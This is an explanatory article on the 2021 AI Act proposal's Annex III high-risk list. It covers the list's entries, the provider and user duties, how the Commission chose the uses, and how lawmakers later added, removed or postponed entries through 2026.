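# The Annex III high-risk list in the European Commission's 2021 AI Act proposal

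## What the 2021 list contained and what being on it meant

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. It began with the *Proposal for a Regulation Laying Down Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence*, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, published on 21 April 2021. The Commission wanted stricter duties for systems that could do more harm, and most of the draft dealt with a class of systems it called high-risk. A company could sell or use a high-risk system in the EU only if the system met requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, among others. Annex III listed specific uses of AI that put a system in that class, grouped into eight numbered areas such as employment and law enforcement.

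High risk was the second-highest of the proposal's four risk levels. Gross (2021), in *Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, a set of slides from the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, presented all four, with examples, to national officials that September. The EU would ban practices at the top level, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, such as recruitment tools and medical devices, were lawful once they complied with the requirements and had passed a check beforehand. Systems at the third level, such as bots that could pass for a human, carried only a duty to inform people. Everything else was free of restrictions.

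### Two routes into the high-risk class

Article 6 of the proposal set out two ways for a system to count as high-risk. The first covered any system that was a product, or a safety component of one, under the existing EU product-safety laws listed in Annex II, if the relevant law also required an outside body to check the product before sale. AI in a surgical robot is the sort of case the Commission had in mind. For machinery, medical devices and toys, the Commission planned to add the new AI requirements to the checks those products already undergo. Cars and aircraft have their own older safety laws, so the Act would not apply to them directly, and the requirements would reach them later through those sectors' rules.

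Article 6(2) also classified the systems listed in Annex III as high-risk. These stand-alone systems were high-risk because of their intended use, not because of any product they were part of. The 2021 text added no further test, so a tool that screened job applications was high-risk, and its maker could not avoid that classification by arguing that the tool was harmless. The wording of the list therefore mattered a great deal, because it alone determined whether a stand-alone system was high-risk. The 2024 Act added a filter in Article 6(3), which exempts some systems within a listed use because they pose no significant risk.

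### The entries

The table gives every use in the 2021 Annex III in plain words, with the official letters.

| Area | Listed uses | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Biometric identification and categorisation of people | (a) identifying people at a distance from their faces or other biometric data, live or afterwards from recordings | 1 |
| 2. Critical infrastructure | (a) safety components in the running of road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity | 1 |
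| 3. Education and vocational training | (a) deciding who gets into an institution, or assigning people to one; (b) assessing students, and people who sit tests commonly required for admission | 2 |
| 4. Employment, management of workers and access to self-employment | (a) recruiting and selecting people, notably advertising vacancies, screening applications and evaluating candidates in interviews or tests; (b) deciding on promotion and dismissal, allocating tasks, and monitoring and evaluating workers | 2 |
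| 5. Essential private services, public services and benefits | (a) judging, for a public authority, who is eligible for benefits and services, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them; (b) assessing creditworthiness or setting credit scores, except where a small provider builds the system for its own use; (c) dispatching emergency services or setting their priorities | 3 |
| 6. Law enforcement | (a) assessing the risk that a person will offend, reoffend or become a victim; (b) lie detection and detection of emotional states; (c) detecting deepfakes; (d) evaluating the reliability of evidence; (e) predicting offences from profiling, or assessing personality traits or past criminal behaviour; (f) profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime; (g) searching large data sets about people for unknown patterns or hidden relationships | 7 |
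| 7. Migration, asylum and border control | (a) lie detection and detection of emotional states; (b) assessing the security, irregular-migration or health risk that a person entering the EU poses; (c) verifying travel and supporting documents; (d) helping to examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits, and related complaints | 4 |
| 8. Administration of justice and democratic processes | (a) helping a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, and to apply the law to the facts | 1 |

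The list has 21 entries in eight areas. Law enforcement has seven and migration four, which together make up slightly more than half. Leaving aside biometrics and essential services, the other four areas have one or two entries each. The tilt towards the state is stronger when entries are counted by user, because 13 of them (all those for law enforcement and migration, plus the benefits and courts entries) name a public body that will use the system or have it used on its behalf.

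These counts describe how the list was drafted, not how many systems it covered, because the entries differ enormously in breadth. Entry 4(b) counts once, but it covers promotion, dismissal, task allocation and staff monitoring, which includes software at a large share of European employers. The police entries are much narrower, and several overlap. A tool that profiles suspects to predict their next offence would fall under 6(e) and 6(f), and probably 6(a). Lie detectors appear twice because the police and the border authorities each have an entry for them.

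### Area and use case

An area heading alone did not make a system high-risk. Under the annex's opening words, high-risk systems were "the AI systems listed in any of the following areas", so a system had to match one of the lettered uses under a heading. For example, the 2021 list did not cover a university's timetabling program, which is used in education but neither admits nor assesses students.

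Two of the headings were broader than the entries under them. The heading of Area 1 mentioned the categorisation of people, which means sorting them into groups by characteristics such as age, sex or ethnic origin, but its only entry concerned identification. The heading of Area 8 mentioned democratic processes, but its only entry concerned courts and did not cover any use connected with elections.

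Whether a system matched an entry depended on its intended purpose, which Article 3 defined as the use the provider intends, as shown in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. The intended purpose often included who would use the system. A deepfake detector was high-risk if it was meant for the police but not if it was meant for a newspaper. An emotion-reading tool for police interviews fell under entry 6(b). No entry covered such a tool when a shop used it to read customers' moods, though entry 4(a) covered its use by an employer on job candidates.

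Under Article 28 of the 2021 proposal, anyone who changed the intended purpose of a high-risk system took over the provider's duties. The proposal had no equivalent rule for someone who took a general tool that was not high-risk and put it to a listed use, but the 2024 Act added one.

Two systems that a court might buy show how the two levels worked together. The first reads a case file, finds the relevant statutes and earlier judgments, and suggests to the judge how the law applies to the facts. This matches entry 8(a) almost word for word, and the system is high-risk even if the judge always makes the final decision, because the entry covers systems that assist. The second removes names from judgments before publication, sends files to the right chamber and tracks deadlines. It also falls within area 8, but it matches no listed use. The Commission confirmed this reading in recital 40 of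 the proposal, which excluded purely ancillary administrative work that does not affect the administration of justice in individual cases and gave the anonymisation of judgments as an example. A search engine that ranks precedents for a judge is harder to classify. It helps with "researching" the law, so the wording probably covers it, although many people would think of it as a library catalogue.

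### What a provider had to do

Once a system matched an entry, most of the work fell to its provider, and it began before the first sale. The provider had to:

- run a risk-management process over the system's whole life;
- use training and test data that were relevant, representative, free of errors and complete;
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs;
- give users clear instructions;
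- design the system so that a person could oversee it and stop it;
- reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The provider also had to have a quality-management system, monitor the product after sale, and report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of learning of them. Most breaches carried a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. The maximum for breaching the data rules was €30 million or 6%, the same as for a banned practice.

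Before selling a high-risk system, the provider had to complete a conformity assessment, which checked that the system met the requirements. For areas 2 to 8, the provider did this itself, without an outside body. It verified its own quality-management system, examined its documentation against the requirements, and confirmed that the design process matched the documentation. It then signed a declaration of conformity and put the CE mark on the product. Banks that provided credit-scoring systems were a partial exception, because the European Commission placed their check inside existing banking supervision. In the memorandum that accompanied the proposal, the Commission defended self-checking on the grounds that AI was moving fast and expertise in auditing it was only beginning to accumulate. That was a reasonable argument in 2021, but self-checking meant that for 20 of the 21 entries, the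 "high-risk" label did not imply that anyone independent had examined the system before people were exposed to it.

The provider then had to register the system in a public EU database. This duty applied only to systems that were high-risk because of Annex III, so the database would have been the one place where an outsider could see which listed systems were on the market. Entries for law enforcement and migration systems would not include the instructions for use.

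The Commission estimated that compliance would cost roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500.

### What a user had to do

Users, whom the 2024 Act calls deployers, had much lighter duties. Under Article 29 they had to follow the instructions, ensure that any input data they controlled suited the system's purpose, monitor its performance, keep the logs, and stop using it and tell the provider if something went seriously wrong. The Commission estimated that human oversight would cost €5,000 to €8,000 a year. Users had no general duty to tell a job applicant or a benefits claimant that a high-risk system was involved in the decision, and public authorities did not have to register the systems they used. The 2024 Act added duties on both points.

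The proposal also exempted some AI components of the EU's large shared databases for borders, asylum and policing, which the agency eu-LISA runs. The exemption covered components put in place before the Act had applied for a year, unless a change in the underlying laws led to a significant redesign. This reduced the effect of area 7, where much of the work relies on those databases.

### Remote biometric identification

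The single entry in area 1, remote biometric identification, followed different rules. It means identifying people at a distance by comparing, say, their faces with a reference database, without knowing beforehand whether they will be present. Article 5 banned police from using it in real time in public places, with exceptions for searches for specific victims such as missing children, for imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and for suspects in serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority had to authorise each use under an exception, though in urgent cases the authorisation could come afterwards. Any use the ban left lawful, including searching recorded footage, was high-risk.

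Two extra safeguards then applied. No user could act on an identification until at least two people had confirmed it. An outside body also had to assess the system, unless the provider chose an internal check, which was allowed only if it had fully applied harmonised standards (technical norms that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request) or equivalent specifications from the Commission. In the memorandum, the Commission described third-party assessment as the rule for these systems, which is somewhat stronger than what Article 43 would have required once the standards existed.

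The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

### From proposal to postponed law

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, kept the 2021 list's eight areas but amended many of its entries before adopting the Act as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 on 13 June 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

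The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for the product route. The lawmakers said they did this because the standards were late, and so were the national authorities that were supposed to supervise the rules. Parliament settled its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council decided on 29 June (the research service's timeline gives 29 May for the adoption, which does not fit the official text). The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

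The omnibus did not change the text of Annex III, but it indirectly affected area 2, which depends on the term "safety component". The European Union narrowed the definition of that term by tying a safety function to the provider's intention to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. The recitals exclude systems meant solely for convenience, efficiency or better performance. A program that balances load on an electricity grid to save money now seems easier to keep off the list, unless its failure would endanger people, which remains a separate ground in the definition.

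A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before 2 December 2027 can keep selling that system without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030, more than nine years after the Commission published its list.

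## How the Commission chose the areas and uses

In its White Paper on AI of February 2020, a policy paper that preceded the proposal, the Commission initially suggested treating an AI application as high-risk only if it met two conditions. It had to be used in a sector where significant risks could be expected, and the use itself had to be likely to cause such risks. The law would list the sectors exhaustively. The Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector. Software that schedules hospital appointments would not be high-risk, despite its sector, because a fault in it would not normally do much damage. Certain exceptional uses would count as high-risk in any sector.

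Parliament proposed a similar scheme in its resolution of October 2020, combining a closed list of sectors, including employment, education, finance and defence, with a list of uses such as recruitment, grading students, granting loans and automated driving.

By April 2021 the Commission had dropped the sectors. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the proposal, explained in a footnote that broad sectors were "not really helpful to identify specific high risk use cases". It argued that a use can be low-risk in a high-risk sector, such as document management in the justice system, or high-risk in a sector that looks safe.

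The justice example is a weak objection to the White Paper, which already excluded harmless uses such as hospital scheduling. A better objection is that a list of dangerous sectors can miss harmful uses in other sectors. A supermarket chain that ranks job applicants by software can harm them as much as a hospital that does the same, but no legislator would list supermarkets as a dangerous sector. Parliament avoided this problem by calling employment a sector, which stretches the meaning of the word a good deal.

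### Whether to have a list at all

Respondents to the public consultation on the White Paper gave only moderate support to limiting new duties to high-risk AI. In the online questionnaire, 42.5% agreed with the limit, 30.6% doubted it, 20.5% had other opinions and 6.3% had no opinion. Among business respondents, 54.6% agreed. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) adds that public authorities also agreed with the limit, while citizens and civil society were more likely to disagree. It estimates that 5% to 15% of all AI applications would be high-risk.

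Respondents were less sure what "high-risk" should mean. Only 449 of the 1,215 contributors answered the question about the White Paper's definition, and 59% of those who answered supported the definition. Among the 408 position papers, 74 called it unclear or in need of improvement. In the free-text answers, four respondents suggested identifying high-risk applications instead of sectors, an approach the Commission later took.

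The staff also considered putting only general criteria in the law and leaving each provider to classify its own system. They conceded that this could be more dynamic and might catch high-risk uses that their own assessment had missed. They rejected it because companies would face legal uncertainty and higher costs in working out whether the rules applied to them. A fixed list is easier for a company to read, but the people who draw it up must foresee which uses will be high-risk. The Article 6(3) filter in the 2024 Act later gave part of that judgement back to providers.

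### The ten criteria

In place of sectors, the staff proposed to ask whether a system's intended use created a high risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, given the probability and severity of the harm. They set out ten criteria for judging this:

- use: how far people already use the system, or are about to;
- past harm: how far it has caused harm, or given rise to significant concerns that it will;
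- severity: how bad the effects of the harm would be;
- scale: whether it could affect many people or whole groups;
- several harms: whether it could cause more than one kind of harm;
- dependence: how far people depend on the outcome, for instance because they cannot opt out;
- vulnerability: how weak their position is in relation to the user of the system;
- reversibility: how far anyone can undo the outcome;
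- remedies: whether people have effective legal remedies;
- existing law: how far EU law already prevents or greatly reduces the risk.

An earlier draft of the proposal, leaked in April 2021, ranked the ten criteria in two groups. According to the text in hervecausse.info's *Proposition de Reglement UE du 21 avril 2021* (2021), a French legal blog's copy of the leak, the assessor always had to consider the first five, called "base-line" criteria, and the other five only where they were relevant to the system's purpose. The impact assessment lists all ten without ranking or weighting them. The Commission also planned to use such criteria when it later added uses to Annex III.

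### Screening the candidates

Commission staff began collecting uses to assess with 132 use cases from ISO/IEC TR 24030, a draft technical report in which the international standards bodies had gathered examples of AI applications. They added the high-risk uses on Parliament's list, suggestions from the consultation, and examples from case law, academic work and reports by international organisations. They also drew on a trial of the EU's AI ethics guidelines, which involved more than 350 stakeholders and 50 in-depth case studies.

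Some of the final entries are easy to trace to these sources. Respondents to the consultation most often named autonomous weapons (at least 41 mentions), followed by remote biometric identification (34), critical infrastructure (28), health (22) and employment (21). Education and credit were not among their top answers, but Parliament had named assessing students and granting loans. Migration was not named among Parliament's uses or the consultation's top answers, but a group of more than 60 NGOs had asked the Commission to ban several uses of AI, including some in border and migration control.

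Annex 5.4, in the second part of the impact assessment, presents the results in a table of nine uses, with the harms, the "especially relevant" criteria and the evidence for each. The table below is a condensed version that uses the short names of the criteria.

| Use | Main harms | Criteria the staff stressed | Evidence they cited includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification in public places | Loss of privacy, dignity and freedom of assembly; a chilling effect on public debate | Use, past harm, severity, scale, several harms, vulnerability | A British appeal ruling on police facial recognition; American tests of accuracy across demographic groups |
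| Dispatching emergency services | Death, injury, damage to property | Use, severity, scale, dependence, vulnerability, reversibility, existing law | A report by the EU's rights agency; an ISO case on earthquake simulation |
| Safety components of public infrastructure | Death, injury, environmental damage, disruption of the economy | Severity, scale, dependence, reversibility, existing law | A German ethics commission's opinion; four ISO cases |
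| Admission and assessment in education | Discrimination; lost chances in education and work | Use, past harm, severity, scale, dependence, remedies, existing law | Errors in Ireland's calculated school grades of 2020; two ISO cases |
| Recruiting and managing workers | Discrimination; loss of privacy; lost chances at work | Use, past harm, severity, vulnerability, remedies, existing law | An Italian ruling against Deliveroo; studies of hiring algorithms; one ISO case |
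| Credit scoring | Discrimination; lost economic chances and access to services | Use, past harm, severity, scale, remedies, existing law | A Finnish tribunal's decision; two ISO cases |
| Deciding on social security benefits | Loss of assistance; discrimination | Use, past harm, severity, scale, dependence, vulnerability | A Dutch ruling on the SyRI system; a Swedish fault that stopped payments to up to 70,000 unemployed people |
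| Predictive policing and "certain other" systems in policing, asylum, migration and border control | Threats to liberty, fair trial, the presumption of innocence and the rule of law | All except several harms | Studies of predictive policing; a visa algorithm that the British Home Office dropped; one ISO case |
| Assisting judicial decisions | Threats to fair trial, liberty and the rule of law | Use, past harm, severity, scale, dependence, vulnerability | An American case on risk scores in sentencing; a Council of Europe charter on AI in courts |

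The table has no scores and no threshold. The staff used phrases such as "high potential to scale" and "growing use in the EU" without defining how much scale or use would be enough. They addressed the rejected candidates as a group in one sentence, explaining that these uses either caused no relevant harm or did not reach a "high" probability or severity of harm. Readers cannot tell which candidates the staff rejected or which criterion each one failed, except for some uses on Parliament's list, which the staff discussed separately.

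Only 11 of the 132 ISO cases appear as evidence in the table, and the entries on biometrics, benefits and courts cite none. An ISO case mainly helps to show that somebody has built or planned an application. The staff relied on court rulings, investigations and research for evidence that applications harm people, which the ISO cases do not provide.

### An example: ranking job applicants

Annex 5.4 covers recruitment together with the management of workers, and much of its reasoning applies directly to software that reads applications and ranks candidates for an employer. The staff found that use was growing in the EU. They saw a high probability that the past recruitment data from which such software learns contained historical biases, and they cited opacity and case law on unlawful use. The effect of an adverse decision on a person's career, income and fundamental rights was "potentially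 very severe". Workers were in a weak position towards employers, including potential ones, and existing law gave them too little protection.

The staff did not discuss scale, dependence or reversibility for this use, so the examples here are only illustrations. If several hundred employers buy the same product, one flaw in it can shut the same people out of several hundred workplaces, whereas a prejudiced manager could shut them out of only one. An applicant who objects to the ranking can usually avoid it only by not applying. An employer can in principle reconsider a rejection, but somebody else may have the job by then. All three considerations favour listing the software, which seems right.

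The staff cited research on hiring algorithms and a complaint about HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates. But the only court ruling in the entry, from Bologna in December 2020, concerned Deliveroo's treatment of couriers who already worked through its platform. That ruling supports regulating the management of workers, which the final list separates from recruitment.

### How much the criteria decide

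Severity is the only criterion that the staff stressed for all nine uses, but it hardly distinguishes them, because they called the potential harm "very severe" in eight cases and "severe" in the ninth, credit scoring. For infrastructure they mentioned neither existing use nor past harm, though the leaked draft had made it compulsory to consider both. It can be reasonable to regulate a dangerous use before the first accident, but this meant that a use could qualify on several different combinations of criteria, and the staff had no rule for which combinations were enough.

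Software that ranks prospective tenants for landlords is not on the list, but it could be described in most of the same terms as software that ranks job applicants, which is. Both may involve bias in past data, weak bargaining power, and serious consequences for the person rejected. Another official could apply the ten criteria in good faith and include tenant ranking. The criteria set out what an assessor should consider, and they would probably exclude a spam filter or a film recommendation, but the result in contested cases depends on judgement.

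Commission staff wrote that "robust and representative evidence" of harm from AI was scarce, because nobody had the data or the means to monitor it. This is in tension with the same document's reference to uses with "demonstrated" high risks. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, the external study for the Commission, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) reported strong evidence that certain uses can significantly affect all the rights in the EU's charter. That finding is compatible with a scarcity of representative evidence. A handful of court cases can establish that benefit algorithms sometimes treat people unlawfully, but not how often they do so, or whether they do worse than the officials they replace. The criterion on past harm avoided this problem by accepting significant concerns as a substitute for recorded harm.

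In *AIA in-depth #3a*, the Dutch organisation ALLAI objected to the criteria themselves, arguing that a limited set favours some considerations and excludes others, contrary to the EU's approach to fundamental rights. The set is fairly broad, so exclusion is not its most obvious fault. The objection is stronger against the criterion on scale, since a wrongful arrest violates a person's rights whether the software is used on ten people or ten million.

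### The Scrutiny Board and the leaked draft

Annex 5.4 was a late addition to the impact assessment. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal quality control body for draft impact assessments, gave the first draft a negative opinion on 18 December 2020. According to the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), the Board asked for "a clear definition and substantiation of the definition and list of high-risk systems". It also asked how anyone could reliably identify high risks in systems that are complex, unpredictable and change over time. The staff added a fuller account of the method and the new annex, and resubmitted the document in late February 2021. The Board's second opinion was positive, with a remaining reservation about costs but no further complaint about the list.

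Tech Monitor, a technology news site, dated the leaked draft to January 2021, between the two submissions. The list already existed by then, in wording very close to the table in Annex 5.4. The leaked draft also contained the ten criteria and a short justification for each use, so somebody had been weighing the risks before the annex was finished. The dates therefore do not prove that the staff wrote the reasons to fit a list they had already settled on.

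The list changed more between January and April. The leaked version, then numbered Annex II, listed 11 uses without sorting them into areas. It grouped them by who would check the system. An outside body would check systems for biometric identification and infrastructure, and the provider would check the other nine. The published proposal had 21 entries and no longer required an outside check for infrastructure. Two of the ten extra entries came from splitting education and employment into two entries each. The other eight were all in law enforcement and migration, which grew from three entries to 11.

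Those 11 entries share a single row in Annex 5.4. Its description is partly circular because it covers predictive policing and certain other systems "with significant impacts on fundamental rights", which the assessment was supposed to establish. The row's sources include serious work on predictive policing and immigration decisions. None of their titles mentions lie detectors or deepfake detection, although some of the reports are broad enough to discuss them. For these entries, the staff published a case for regulating police and border AI in general but explained little about why the list includes these particular uses.

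The published list also differs in smaller ways from the staff's assessment and the leaked draft. The staff assessed biometric identification in publicly accessible places, but the final entry has no such limit. The leaked draft covered software that predicts crime or social unrest to decide where to send patrols. The published entry on predicting offences requires the profiling of individuals, so a system that only maps risky streets seems to fall outside it, though Annex 5.4 still refers only to "predictive policing". On employment, the published proposal was broader than the leaked draft. *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI*, a Wolters Kluwer commentary on labour law, welcomed its explicit mention of self-employed and platform workers, which the draft had lacked.

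### Where the eight areas came from

The areas are harder to explain than the uses. Neither the leaked list nor the table in Annex 5.4 contains any areas. The closest thing to a reason is in the footnote where the staff rejected broad sectors and added that "more specific fields" could serve to limit later changes to the list. This explains why the Commission's power to add uses was limited by area, but not why these eight areas were chosen.

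The drafters most likely chose the uses first and then sorted them into areas. Area 5, on essential services, combines three items from the leaked list that have little else in common: benefits, credit scoring and the dispatch of ambulances and fire engines. If so, they had no need to consider whether housing or insurance, for example, deserved its own area, because no use in the draft required one. This is an inference from the order of the drafts, and the drafters may have had other, unpublished reasons.

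### Directorate A's part

DG CNECT led the work on the proposal. The Brussels think tank CEPS carried out the external study with two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone. They reviewed the evidence on risks, analysed 6,667 free-text answers and 408 position papers from the consultation, and estimated the costs of compliance. The study's title page lists DG CNECT's Directorate A, responsible for artificial intelligence and digital industry, and gives its Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Excellence unit as the contact.

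Renda and colleagues concluded that AI risks depend heavily "on the context and the specific use", which is consistent with the decision to list uses rather than sectors. But they completed the final manuscript only in April 2021, so any influence on the January list would have come through earlier versions. The study carries a notice that it reflects only its authors' views.

A stray link in the impact assessment is more direct evidence of the directorate's involvement. In a footnote on social scoring, a reference to a report on Denmark links to an internal folder of Directorate A's shared documents, named after the impact assessment, where its staff evidently gathered material. A group of officials from the Secretariat-General and 22 other departments and services, including those for justice, employment and home affairs, also met in November 2020 and January 2021, before each submission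 to the Board. The European Commission published the meeting dates and the group's membership, but not who proposed which entry, so the source of the eight extra uses in policing and migration is unknown.

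## Disputes over what was listed and what was left out

The European Commission's list covered most of the high-risk uses that Parliament had named six months earlier. In one footnote of the impact assessment, the Commission explained why it left out the others.

The omission of algorithmic trading is the easiest to defend. A 2017 regulation already required investment firms to test their trading algorithms and to be able to cancel all their orders at once. Trading software is also not used to make decisions about an individual's job, benefits or liberty, which are the subject of most of Annex III.

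The staff left out military systems for a legal reason that did not concern their risk. Defence belongs to the EU's common foreign and security policy, which has its own treaty rules. The Slovenian Presidency drafted the first compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), in November after 18 governments had sent written comments. This text also excluded national security. The 2024 Act kept both exclusions, so it does not cover autonomous weapons, the application that respondents to the Commission's consultation had named most often.

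For brokering, taxation and emission controls, the staff wrote that existing legislation was sufficient and that there was too little evidence of harm from AI. They did not name the legislation, and they left open adding these uses later. The Slovenian Presidency added the control of emissions and pollution to area 2, but the Act does not include that entry. The Act also leaves out taxation, and under the recitals of both the proposal and the Act, the police entries do not cover the administrative procedures of tax and customs authorities. As a result, software that flags people for benefit fraud can be high-risk while software that flags them for a tax audit usually is not, although a false accusation could be ruinous in either case. Parliament had also named waste management, which the Commission omitted without giving a reason.

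### Elections

The staff thought that two other proposals, for the Digital Services Act (DSA) and an e-Privacy regulation, covered electoral processes and political campaigns. Neither was law in April 2021. The DSA passed in 2022 and requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to elections. The e-Privacy regulation, proposed in 2017, never passed, and the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

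The Commission staff's argument was reasonable for large platforms but weak for campaigns, because the two laws together would still have left a gap. A company that sells campaign software to political parties is not a platform, so if its program writes a different message for each voter and the party emails the messages, the DSA does not require anyone to test the program. Privacy rules might require consent for the emails, but they would not impose the Act's duties on accuracy or human oversight. The Commission proposed a separate regulation on political advertising in November 2021, seven months after its staff had treated the subject as covered.

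Parliament put elections back on the list in its negotiating position of June 2023, and the final Act includes them. The adopted entry, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote, which makes a chatbot built to win over undecided voters high-risk. It excludes systems whose output voters are not directly exposed to, such as tools for organising a campaign, including programs that plan canvassing routes.

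A program that tells campaign staff which voters are persuadable is harder to classify. Voters never see their scores, but the scores affect which messages they receive. Whether the entry applies also depends on a system's intended purpose, so a general chatbot that gives voting advice when asked probably falls outside it.

### Insurance, infrastructure and recommender systems

Parliament had named insurance in 2020 as a risky sector but not as a risky use, so the Commission did not have to explain leaving it out, and the footnote does not mention it. The Slovenian Presidency proposed an entry covering premium setting, underwriting and claims assessment. The Act's entry is narrower and covers only risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. People who are priced out of health insurance may have no good alternative, which is a strong reason for listing that use. The case for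 leaving out claims assessment is less obvious, since a wrongly refused claim can hurt a sick person as much as a high premium.

The Presidency also added systems that control digital infrastructure or serve as its safety components. The lawmakers kept only the safety components of critical digital infrastructure. The Act's recitals give the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, and they exclude components meant solely for cybersecurity.

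In 2023 Parliament wanted to list the recommender systems that the largest social media platforms use to choose which user-generated content each user sees. The final Act does not list them. The argument that other laws already cover the risks is much stronger here than it was for elections, because Parliament's entry applied only to platforms that the Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires to assess the risks of their systems and submit to audits. In the Digital Omnibus of 2026, the European Union gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of enforcing the AI Act for AI that is part of very large platforms, and made the DSA's risk assessments and audits the starting point for examining that AI.

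### Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

The Commission's 2021 proposal listed emotion detection as a separate high-risk use only for police and border authorities. Elsewhere, users generally only had to tell people that such a system was operating. The same duty applied to biometric categorisation, which Annex III did not list at all. In its *European Commission adoption consultation* (2021), EDRi, a network of 45 digital-rights NGOs, asked for bans on inferring people's emotions or inner thoughts and on categorising them by their human features. The EU's data protection authorities had made a similar request in June 2021.

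Lawmakers banned some of these uses and added others to the high-risk list. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons, and it bans biometric categorisation that deduces characteristics such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation. Area 1 of the list now includes emotion recognition elsewhere, such as in a shop that uses it on customers, and biometric categorisation by sensitive or protected attributes that is not banned.

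### Whether to ban some uses instead

Before the proposal, EDRi and more than 60 other NGOs asked the Commission in an open letter to ban predictive policing, individual risk assessments in criminal law, AI in border and migration control, and AI that allocates social security benefits. The Commission considered and rejected these bans. Its staff replied that the new requirements would make such systems sufficiently transparent, accurate and non-discriminatory, and subject to meaningful human oversight. They added, without citing evidence, that the systems could help public authorities allocate scarce resources and might even reduce the discrimination that occurs when officials decide case by case.

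EDRi repeated most of the demands after the proposal appeared. It called for a ban on AI that purports to predict future behaviour in policing and criminal justice, and on uses in migration control that undermine the right to claim asylum, because it considered both incompatible with fundamental rights. It also argued that the Commission had applied a product-safety framework to a technology whose harms depend heavily on context, and that the ban on social scoring was too narrow to cover a system like SyRI, which the Dutch government had used to look for welfare fraud.

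The Commission's safeguards address faults in a system, such as biased data or an official who accepts every output, but not objections to its purpose. Police software that predicted reoffending accurately, and equally well for every ethnic group, could meet all the requirements, and the police would still be treating people as suspects for things they had not done. Benefits are different, because an authority has to decide somehow who is eligible, and the officials it would otherwise rely on also make mistakes and discriminate. The Commission's reply therefore seems fairly strong for benefits and weak for crime prediction. Migration has elements of both, since authorities must decide asylum claims but don't have to score travellers by their supposed risk.

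In June 2023 Parliament voted to ban predictive policing based on profiling, location or past criminal behaviour. The final ban is narrower and covers predictions that a person will commit a crime only if those predictions rest *solely* on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits. A tool that also uses evidence linking the person to a crime can remain lawful and high-risk. In practice, a lot will depend on how much that evidence must contribute before a prediction no longer rests "solely" on profiling.

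The European Commission now counts nine banned practices. The omnibus added one of them, which covers AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. None of the nine is specific to benefits or migration, so the Commission's 2021 position on those two areas largely prevailed.

EDRi had also feared that a fully harmonised EU law might prevent member states from setting higher standards. The lawmakers partly addressed this by adding to the headings of areas 1, 6 and 7 that they cover systems only "in so far as their use is permitted under relevant Union or national law". Listing a police use therefore does not make it lawful where another law forbids it.

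### The objection that the list caught too much

Companies and governments complained that the proposal covered too much. Its definition of AI included statistical methods that businesses had used for decades, and several entries on the list were broad enough to cover harmless tools. In a 2023 study, the German institute appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems used in companies. It classified 18% as high-risk and could not clearly classify another 40%. The 18% is not far above the Commission's estimate of 5% to 15%, so the unclear cases are the more serious problem. A company that cannot tell whether its system is on the list may have to pay for compliance anyway or not launch the product.

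The Council of the EU began to narrow the text in November 2021. The Slovenian Presidency redefined AI to exclude more traditional software. It limited the entry on allocating tasks at work to systems that allocate them based on a person's behaviour or traits, which leaves out a program that simply gives the next delivery to the nearest driver. It also deleted the entry on police use of crime analytics, which searches large data sets for hidden patterns.

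In its position of December 2022, the Council removed police deepfake detection, crime analytics and the verification of travel documents from the list, and all three deletions survived into the Act. The deletions of deepfake detection and document verification are easy to accept. A deepfake detector can be wrong, but the Commission had published little to explain why it belonged beside software that predicts who will offend. Removing crime analytics is more contestable because it searches data about large numbers of people, though a tool that profiles individuals during an investigation still falls under another police entry.

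Credit scoring was a more difficult case because many lenders use logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that weighs factors such as income and past defaults, and staff can usually explain its results. In December 2021 the European Central Bank suggested that creditworthiness systems should not be high-risk if they relied only on such regressions or on decision trees, operated under human supervision, and had only a minor impact on the assessment. The objection has some force, since opacity was one of the reasons for regulating AI. But a simple formula can also discriminate, for instance by using a postcode closely correlated with ethnic origin, and being refused a loan affects the applicant in the same way whichever method the lender uses.

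The lawmakers kept credit scoring on the list but exempted systems for detecting financial fraud. They also removed the 2021 exception for small providers that build a system for their own use. The Commission had justified that exception in the proposal's recitals by saying that such systems had a very limited impact and that people could go elsewhere. The final entry is therefore stricter on small lenders than the Commission's, even though most of the industry pressure had been for looser rules.

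### The Article 6(3) filter

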